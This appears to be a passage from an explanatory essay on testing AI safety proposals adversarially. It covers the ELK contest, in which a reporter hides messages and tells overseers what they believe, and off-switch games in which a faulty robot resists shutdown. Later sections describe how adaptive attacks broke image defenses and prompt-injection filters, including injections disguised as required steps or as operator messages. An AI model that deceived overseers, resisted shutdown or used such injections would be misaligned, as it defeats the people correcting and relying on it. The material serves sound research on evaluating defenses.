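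The results include sensitivity points, decisions that strongly affect one quality of the system, and tradeoff points, decisions that improve one quality but worsen another. The choice of who may change a file's label is a sensitivity point for secrecy. The length of the approved-address list is a tradeoff point, because a short list prevents leaks but blocks more legitimate mail. The evaluators also list risks, which are decisions that may cause trouble later.

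The method leaves a gap for safety work because everyone who takes part wants the system to succeed, and attackers aren't included. The analysis is also still expert opinion, since nobody runs the system. A lone author could still copy the useful part in an afternoon by asking five people who had no hand in the design how it might fail, and publishing every answer along with what the design would do in each case. Scenarios collected this way deserve more weight than the author's own, particularly if the author admits that the design fails some of them.

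### Builder and breaker

Alignment researchers have a more adversarial way to test proposals on paper. In the method Paul Christiano uses, a "builder" proposes a strategy for training an AI system. A "breaker" then describes a situation, consistent with current knowledge, in which the strategy would produce a bad system. The builder revises the strategy, the breaker looks for another such situation, and they repeat the process. The breaker only has to show that the strategy doesn't rule out the failure, even if the failure is unlikely.

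Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded about a year earlier, offered prizes for proposals that could survive this kind of attack. The problem was "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and places a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond still on its pedestal. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since it had to work out what the camera would see, but a person watching the footage notices nothing.

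The goal is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The trainers can reward only the answers they believe are correct, so two different kinds of reporter would get the highest reward. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's state implies about the world. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, which is when an honest answer matters most. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the result as an AI with no reason to prefer the truth to what the questioner thinks is true.

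The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample published so far, so that the breaker would have to "specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. The center's *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and that the judges awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

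In one popular family of proposals, builders suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI do some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help more than a human simulator's answers. The breaker replied that a reporter could say what a person would believe and hide the useful information in its choice of words. Builders then proposed removing the wording, such as by allowing only a few possible answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker's next reporter hid its message in facts that nobody could check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Builders could exclude questions about the moon, but whenever someone may have tampered with the camera, many relevant facts are just as hard to check.

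The center sorted about 90 percent of the entries in this way, by the counterexample that defeats them. A few other families:

| Strategy | Counterexample | Highest award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator always gives the same answer for the same footage | The reporter varies its answers at random among the stories that fit the footage | Honorable mention |
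| Penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes slightly | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change to the state and a large change to the world | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, so that each needs only a small update to stay honest | A stronger predictor may start modelling the world in a completely new way, which is harder to translate than to ignore | Prize |
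| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but no longer reveals what a person would believe | The compression step can itself simulate the person | Prize |

Every family of proposals in the center's summary, including those that won prizes, comes with a counterexample. A prize meant that a proposal had forced the breaker to think of something new, and a funder who assumed that a winning proposal would probably work would have been badly mistaken. The center also warned that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of low value, and admitted to fuzzy judgment calls and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

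The center graded counterexamples by how much they assumed, because no design could survive a breaker who is free to assume the worst about everything. It considered hidden messages in wording to be almost always possible, so proposals that failed to prevent them got at most an honorable mention. The version with uncheckable facts needed a further pessimistic assumption, so proposals that failed only on that version could win a prize. For the compression strategy, the center was not sure that its own counterexample was computationally feasible. Reviewers can grade counterexamples to other proposals the same way, giving much more weight to one that needs only a careless clerk than to one that needs three unlikely things to be true at once.

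### The off-switch game

Attacks on paper are easier to judge when the proposal is mathematical. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied why a machine might let people switch it off. Most goals give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve them once it is off. They proposed a machine that pursues whatever the human wants but is uncertain what that is. When the human presses the switch, the machine gets evidence about what the human wants.

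In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or presses the switch. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, the robot's incentive to wait is

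Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average according to the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

The main theorem assumes a perfectly rational human, who allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which can't be less than either the average of *U* or 0, so Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, Δ is greater than 0 and waiting is strictly the best choice.

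Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human stops the bad action, so the advantage of waiting, Δ, is 4. If the human instead makes the wrong choice a fraction *m* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*m*, and the robot does better to bypass the human once *m* is above 0.4. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting is worth 10 − 10*m*, and even a very small error rate gives it a reason to bypass the human.

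Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for less-than-rational humans and thought the behaviour was sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They acknowledged that the game has only one round and that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*, and they left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

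### Carey's counterexamples

Within a year, Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the programmers have made a mistake and the model is wrong. "Corrigible" describes a system that lets people correct it or switch it off, and CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. Carey chose this case because people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the machine.

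In Carey's game, a number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, or a safe action worth 1. The human recommends one. In 90 percent of cases, the robot has the correct formula. In the other 10 percent, a programmer has typed a plus for the minus, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the human recommends. Even with perfect advice from the human, the average result is

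0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

The last term is the 5 percent of cases in which the formula is wrong and θ is 1.

It does not help to add an off switch that the human can press after the robot starts the risky action but before it does any damage. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it carries on. Under the theorem, a robot has a strict reason to wait only if it thinks the action might be bad, and this robot puts that probability at zero. The robot also allows for a small chance that the human has made a mistake, so ignoring the order looks better to it than obeying.

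Carey then tried some repairs:

- **Force the robot to obey the shutdown order.** The human can now recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, so the average is 0.9.
- **Let the forced robot find a route that avoids the switch.** A faulty robot takes it, and the average is negative again.
- **Pay the robot a large reward for shutting down.** Faulty robots shut down, but so do working ones, and nobody gets any benefit.
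- **Pay it exactly what it expected to earn by carrying on.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain, for example because the switch's parts are useful for something else.

The game refutes a broader claim that readers might take from the theorem, that uncertainty about human wishes is enough to make a machine accept shutdown. The 10 percent error rate is invented, so the game does not estimate how often real robots would resist. Carey wanted the switch to depend on one small module that engineers could verify, so that it would work even if much of the rest of the system was wrong. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework.

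### The reply, and more counterexamples

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that a robot treats a shutdown command as evidence and can therefore decide against shutting down. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell largely accepted the mechanism behind Carey's objection. In follow-up work, he and Smitha Milli had simulated robots whose models lacked some of the things people care about. When enough was missing, a robot could disobey its very first order and end up "confidently wrong". Irrelevant extra considerations did much less harm because the robot eventually learned to ignore them.

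Hadfield-Menell concluded that how a robot should treat orders depends on how well its designers have captured what matters. If they have captured it well, as perhaps with a self-driving car, the robot should weigh an order against its other evidence; otherwise it should simply obey, at least for a long initial period. He also described these games as primarily a tool for analysis, and did not claim that building current systems this way would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe.

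That is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it means a safety engineer can't use the theorem for what they would most want it for. Someone has to judge whether the designers captured what matters, and the game doesn't help with that. Designers who could be sure they had captured it would have much less need for an off switch.

Other assumptions also turned out to matter. Eight years after the original paper, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human rational and the model correct but gave the two players different information. In their example, the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. An assistant has code to delete some files, and only the assistant knows whether it is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

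| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human. Garber and colleagues also proved that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less often. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original paper, was one of those colleagues.

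The blog post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes three more assumptions, namely that there is only one round, that the human is rational and that feedback is free. With 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down may stay on because it could propose something better in the next round. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes that. The post is more optimistic than Carey because its disobedient robots mostly pause or ask again instead of taking the action the human refused. But a commenter points out that a wrong model is the more serious problem, and Carey's faulty robot does take the refused action.

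*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers what it calls the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The design gives a machine five goals in strict order of priority, with deference to humans above the task. It covers several rounds and unequal information, including some of the conditions that caused problems for the original game. A reviewer would still want to know what happens if a programmer gets the deference goal wrong.

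### What surviving a paper attack is worth

A failed search for a counterexample is evidence for a design only to the extent that the people searching would probably have found a flaw if one existed. Years in print are a poor guide to whether they would have, as OCB2 showed. A footnote in the 2016 off-switch paper already mentions that the robot may lack facts the human knows, but Garber and colleagues' results about unequal information came eight years later.

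It matters a lot who tried to break the proposal. Authors tend to check the attacks they designed against, and they have spent months explaining to themselves why the design works, which is what raised the students' confidence in Hirt and Markman's experiment. Adding more people helps less if they all think alike. The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how much the 197 entries to its contest converged, mostly on approaches it had already considered. The center, which attacked the entries, then consisted of only Christiano and Mark Xu, according to the forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. They were skilled and knew the problem better than anyone, but a proposal that survived their attacks would have been tested by only two people.

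Rewards matter because finding flaws takes work. The center advertised its prizes for strategies, so most entrants had a reason to propose strategies rather than attack them. Public competitions for new ciphers encourage attacks better, because rival teams can build their reputations by breaking each other's entries. There is usually no reward for attacking an obscure proposal by a lone author. If nobody has published an attack on it, the most likely reason is that nobody has tried, so the lack of attacks is almost no evidence that the proposal is sound.

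A funder can change this quite cheaply. The average ELK prize was about $7,800, probably much less than the cost of a prototype. For a similar sum, a funder could hire two outsiders with relevant experience to spend a week or two trying to break a proposal, with a bonus if they succeed. Their report should list both the failed and successful attacks, the hours they spent, and any changes the author made during the test, since an attack that failed against an earlier version may work against the current one.

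Even a very good attack on paper can find flaws only in what has been written down. For example, nobody could have found the line-break bug in Verdi's server by reading the protocol.

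## The record of defenses against adversarial examples

Researchers have spent more than a decade building defenses against adversarial examples and breaking each other's. The task is about as simple as a safety problem gets. A program that sorts pictures into categories should still sort them correctly after someone slightly changes the pixels. Anyone can easily show that a defense has failed by running the program on the altered pictures and counting the mistakes. If plausible designs usually worked in this field, reviewers would have some reason to give credit to untested designs elsewhere.

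Most of the experiments use two collections of small pictures. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object. The attacker may usually change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This limit is usually 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, for CIFAR-10, where the change is hard to see. **Robust accuracy** is the share of pictures that the program still classifies correctly after an attack within the limit. Random guessing among the ten categories gives about 10 percent.

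### How the attacks work

Training a neural network means calculating, over and over, how to adjust its internal numbers so that it makes fewer mistakes. An attacker with a copy of the network does nearly the same calculation but adjusts the picture. For a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, where *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is, the attacker repeats this step, perhaps a hundred times:

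*x* ← clip(*x* + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*)))

The gradient, ∇*L*, shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would increase or reduce the error. The attacker changes every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that increases the error, and "clip" limits each pixel's total change to ε.

In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini shows a picture of a tabby cat before and after such an attack. The two images look the same to a person, but the network labels the second one guacamole with 99 percent confidence. Carlini took part in all five attack studies described below.

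The search works only if the gradient points somewhere useful. Many defenses spoiled the gradient without removing the pictures that fool the network.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 no defense could reliably classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea, rather than picking out weak ones. They first simulated a strong attacker who did not know a detector was present. Even on this easy test, six of the ten did significantly worse than people had believed. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack for each detector. Against these attacks, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

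One group trained a network to sort images into the ten digits and an eleventh category for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5 percent of attacks by people who didn't know about the extra category. When Carlini and Wagner took that category into account, their attack succeeded every time, and they had to change the images only about 10 percent more than without the defense.

Another detector used a real statistical difference between natural and altered MNIST digits. The difference came from the blank border around each digit, where pixels are almost always exactly zero, because the attacks of the time happened to change those pixels. It disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, so the detector's designers had mistaken a property of MNIST for a property of adversarial examples.

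A third detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected pictures that got inconsistent answers. When Carlini and Wagner first tailored an attack to it, the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered pictures. A less persistent tester could have stopped there and reported a partial success, but Carlini and Wagner worked out why their search was getting stuck, set it up differently, and eventually defeated all ten detectors.

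### Nine defenses from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but came without a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call *obfuscated gradients*, and their attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly.

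Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the network. A very small change in a pixel's brightness usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Images that fool the network still exist, and the attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient, then testing the finished image with the rounding restored.

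Randomness can hide the gradient too. One defense resized and padded each picture at random, so a gradient calculated for one run misled an attacker on the next. The paper proposing it called an attack that covered many of the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over the possible choices. Another defense, PixelDefend, processed the picture through so many successive steps that the gradient shrank to nothing, and its paper also described an attack through the whole system as too difficult. Replacing those steps with a simple stand-in, for the gradient calculation only, made the attack work.

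| Defense | Robust accuracy in the authors' tests | After the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turn each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, and train on attacked pictures | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations: rebuild the picture, for example from small clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: move the picture towards a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

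Thermometer encoding made training on attacked pictures less effective as a defense. According to Athalye and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 47 percent accuracy under attack without the encoding and less with it.

### Thirteen defenses whose authors had attacked them

The obvious remedy was for authors to attack their own designs, and by 2020 nearly all of them did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from the three main machine-learning conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea. Most of the defenses' authors had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still bypassed all thirteen and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended network.

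The attacks needed no new techniques. Some authors had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had set their attack to maximise a quantity that did not correspond to success, so even a perfect search could have ended with a picture the network still classified correctly. One defense deliberately made the gradient chaotic. Carlini (2020) adds in a blog post about the project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, that authors often argued at length that a broken search did not explain their results, when it did.

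Carlini does not think the authors were dishonest. Someone who has spent six months on a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result they could not publish. Each big conference was also receiving 50 to 100 defense papers, more than the few qualified reviewers could check.

This matters when a proposal's authors report that they attacked it themselves. Such an attack is better than none and may reveal an obvious flaw, but all thirteen of these defenses had got past both their authors and the conference reviewers.

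### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras, appeared at one of the top computer security conferences in 2024. It cleans a picture before passing it to an ordinary classifier, and its authors claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 percent to 11 percent. As Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, recounts, the authors released four versions of the code over the following weeks, and each one fell to a tiny change:

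1. The test code replaced Sabre's gradient with a rough stand-in, although the real gradient was available and much more useful. Carlini removed the stand-in by editing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0 percent.
2. The authors added a rounding step that was not in the paper, with their own smooth approximation of rounding. The approximation's gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so the attack software moved away from the pictures it was looking for. Carlini inserted one function call, and the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.
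3. The next version rounded to eight levels with no approximation. Carlini switched off that line during the attack and switched it back on for the final test. Robust accuracy was 0 percent.
4. The authors then removed the rounding. Their own attack now raised accuracy to 100 percent, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of α in the attack step, and accuracy fell to 4 percent.

The authors had said that rounding was a necessary part of the original defense, and also that the fourth version, which had no rounding, was the code behind the original experiments. Carlini points out that these statements cannot both be true. Every repair was in effect a new defense that nobody had tested. An unbuilt proposal is even easier to change, since the author can answer each objection by adding a sentence, so a reviewer should insist on judging one fixed version.

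### A defense that looked better

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", also from 2024, was a more serious candidate. The defense, designed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, combines the network's judgements of several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions. They had tested it with AutoAttack, a respected ready-made set of attacks, and reported high but believable results. When they attacked a blank image with "cat" as the target, something catlike appeared, which suggested that the network relied on the same features people do and that its gradients were useful.

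Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense from its official code and improved their attack one step at a time. The figures are for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| The basic attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attacking a copy with a simpler method of combining the judgements | 32.6% |
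| Averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps and other routine adjustments | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, robust accuracy fell from 48 to 14 percent as the attacks improved. A tester could have stopped after any of these attacks and published the result. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it further.

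### Warning signs in a paper

A reader can often spot a faulty evaluation without running any code. Most of the signs below come from a list by Athalye and colleagues.

| Warning sign | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack | The longer search must be getting stuck | Sabre |
| Attackers without a copy of the network do better than attackers with one | Extra access can't make an attacker weaker | Thermometer encoding: 67% accuracy against the first, 80% against the second |
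| Accuracy stays high however much the attacker may change | Someone who can change everything should always succeed | Sabre |
| Accuracy rises under attack | The attacker would have done better to leave the input alone | Sabre on speech recordings: 84% normally, up to 96% under attack |
| Random changes succeed where the attack fails | A working search should beat luck | None of the five studies gives one |

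The third sign can be checked with simple arithmetic. In the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) discusses Sabre's reported accuracy of over 60 percent on MNIST when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. Such an attacker can turn both black pixels (0) and white pixels (1) mid-grey (0.5), making every image the same grey square. No program could then identify more than about 10 percent of the digits. A paper at the same conference a year earlier reported results for changes of up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

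Carlini also gave GPT-4 images from the Sabre paper and a published checklist, and it spotted two of the impossible results. Reviewers could run the same check in minutes with any current model.

The Ensemble paper had none of these obvious signs, but an existing test exposed the problem. The tester rebuilds the last layer of the network so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the paper's own attack, which should succeed every time. It succeeded only 60 percent of the time, so it was too weak to provide much evidence about the real defense. The same idea should work for other designs. Before trusting a report that testers found no way past an agent's gate, a reviewer could ask them to test a gate with a known hole.

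### What held up

The two defenses in the 2018 study that did not obfuscate gradients both used **adversarial training**. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered picture. In symbols, training looks for network settings θ that minimise

E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ],

the average error on the worst picture the attacker can make by adding a change δ to each pixel within the limit. The inner "max" is itself an attack, repeated for each batch of training pictures. The better-known of the two defenses, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its authors' claims. The other kept only 15 percent, against smaller changes, but its authors had claimed just 16.

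Adversarial training depends on a strong attack to generate the training examples. Thermometer encoding used a weak one, so its network had little resistance to a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues found the same mistake in several later papers. The protection is also limited to the kind of change the network trained on, so a network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

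Adversarial training also reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracy of 82 to 94 percent for adversarially trained models on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.44 percent for an undefended reference model.

**Certified defenses** come with a mathematical guarantee. One kind calculates a lower limit on the network's robustness to a stated type of attack. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, often about 1,000, and takes a vote among the network's answers, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Zhang and colleagues list both, together with adversarial training, as the approaches that have worked. These guarantees cover only changes within the stated limit, so they do not apply to a sticker on a stop sign. Running a network 1,000 times for every picture is also too slow for many uses.

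### Nine thousand papers later

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and classified 93.68 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. It uses adversarial training with 300 million extra synthetic pictures. The model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still lists it first.

The second-placed entry adds a filtering step to this network. It scored 75.28 percent against AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place. An attack that accounted for the filter lowered its score to 73.10 percent, slightly below that of the network without the filter.

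An increase from 47 to almost 74 percent in eight years is real progress, though still far below what a five-year-old could do. Carlini explains in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the trend looked roughly linear in 2020, and extending it would have given about 90 percent by 2024, but improvement slowed sharply. By 2024, researchers had written about nine thousand papers on the topic.

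Carlini warned alignment researchers that their problem is harder. "Classify this picture correctly" is a precise goal, but nobody has a formula for "never explain how to build a bomb", so an attacker's software has nothing exact to maximise and testers cannot be sure they have looked properly. Carlini could tell within two days whether a defense for image classifiers worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Text might be easier to defend than pictures, because there are fewer ways to change it, but success would be harder to verify. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument at greater length.

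Carlini advised choosing a problem that doesn't include adversarial examples as a special case. Ahn's safe-stop protocol partly follows this advice, since the gate is meant to hold even when someone has fooled the working AI. But if a trained classifier decides which documents count as "confidential", an attacker can target the classifier, and the record of image defenses is then directly relevant.

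### How far the record can be trusted

Across the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020, attackers at least partly broke 30 of 32 defenses, and the other two both used adversarial training. Someone who expects new designs to do better could object that researchers who specialize in attacks choose defenses they expect to break.

This objection is fair for Sabre, which attracted attention because its results were impossible, and for Carlini's total of more than 30 broken defenses, which doesn't show how many would have held. It is much weaker against the three larger studies. The 2017 and 2018 studies chose their samples by simple rules. Tramèr and colleagues did choose their thirteen, but they report on every defense they selected, so they did not drop any that held up. Their sample also favours variety, so the thirteen failures cannot all be repeats of a single flawed idea.

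Another weakness is that the same few people did most of this work. However, others can check their results by testing whether the altered pictures fool the network. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and offered to share code or altered pictures with the teams behind all thirteen defenses. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

Attackers also make mistakes. The first version of the Ensemble evaluation had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times larger than the agreed limit, so its results were wrong. Fort, whose defense was being evaluated, found the bug. The corrected attack still reduced robust accuracy to about 11 percent, and a second team, working separately with a different attack, reduced it to about 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program that is independent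 of the attack. A reviewer who hears that a design has been broken should ask whether anyone has done an equivalent check.

"Broken" also covers different degrees of failure. Attacks on Defense-GAN, one of the nine from 2018, succeeded only 45 percent of the time. Another of the nine was never meant as a defense, according to the researchers who proposed it. One of the 2017 detectors forced attackers to alter MNIST digits so much that people could begin to notice.

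The figure of 30 out of 32 is therefore not a failure rate for AI safety proposals in general. These defenses faced an unusually powerful attacker, with a full copy of the network and control over every pixel, whereas a gate that compares an address with a list gives an attacker no gradient to follow. But most of these defenses had working code, experiments and the approval of expert reviewers, and an unimplemented proposal usually has none of these. In this field, a good explanation of why a design should work, even with the authors' own test results, was a poor guide to whether it would survive a competent attacker.

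### Attacks by AI agents

AI agents have begun to automate adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 75 defenses and asked them to produce images that got past each one. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. Twenty-four of the defenses were tidy versions written as exercises for students, and the other 51 used the messy code that researchers had released. Together, the best agents broke 87 percent of the exercises and 37 percent of the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 alone broke 13 percent of the real defenses, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent. Models have improved much since then, so an agent today would probably do better.

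The real defenses came from a search of more than 600,000 papers. Carlini and colleagues narrowed these to 211 varied defenses with public code, but they could run the code for only 46, mostly because the rest depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. In their first tests, no agent could break any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. An agent may fail because of the software rather than the strength of the defense, so a failure is much weaker evidence than a success.

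The attacks in those tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Agents can now also invent methods of attack. In *Claudini* (2026), their attacks on language models beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper argues that this kind of automated attack should be the minimum test for any defense. *AutoDojo* (2026) provides an automated attacker for defenses against prompt injection.

At these prices, researchers with working code have little excuse not to attack it before publication, and a reviewer can reasonably ask for the attack logs. An unimplemented proposal gives an agent nothing to attack, which is a good reason to pay for a small prototype wherever a team could build one.

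## The record of defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks

An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers, so defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks are more relevant to most current agent proposals than image defenses are. Their record is shorter than that of image defenses and, so far, no better.

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere released the central study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., USENIX Security 2026). They attacked twelve recent defenses, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. Six months earlier, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang et al., 2025) had bypassed all eight defenses it tested,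 with success rates consistently above 50 percent.

### Twelve defenses of four kinds

| Approach | What the designers did | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Added instructions or markers that keep the model on its intended task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trained the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
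| Filtering | Put a separate detector before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Added a hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the team tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection. Most of those tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, travel bookings and chat messages. Its software checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

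AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against the first two prompting defenses as little as 1 percent of the time. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of the request. Repeating the request does not help against the adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

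MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Like StruQ and Circuit Breakers, it trains the model on attacks generated with known methods, and the protection did not carry over to new attacks. The same had happened with image defenses trained on weak attacks. Most of the attacks on these models were written to look like messages from whoever runs the system.

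Most of the filters are small language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Many of the injections that got past them read like routine office notes. A filter strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of genuine mail.

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it, so the system rejects the text. Attackers got past this check by subtly redefining the task instead of replacing it.

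The MELON defense runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the incoming text probably caused it. Attack software given no information about this design succeeded 76 percent of the time, because some injections worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the software full details of the design, it soon produced text that had different effects in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95 percent. Secrecy had therefore kept the rate about 19 percentage points lower, and publishing a proposal of this kind removes that protection.

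### How the attacks searched

Gradient search works well on images but is unreliable for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. The team used it on only one defense. For most of the others, they used a loop that needs no access to the model's internals. One language model wrote eight candidate injections at a time, and the software placed each one where the agent would read it. A second model rated the results from 1 to 10. The software then gave the first model a selection of past attempts, with their scores, to improve on.

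The search could make up to 800 queries but rarely needed them all. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense, the median successful search took 13 queries. Defenses raised that median to between 14 and 46, so even the one that slowed the search most added only 33 queries to the median.

Another version used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. Its early attempts against Data Sentinel all scored poorly. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them.

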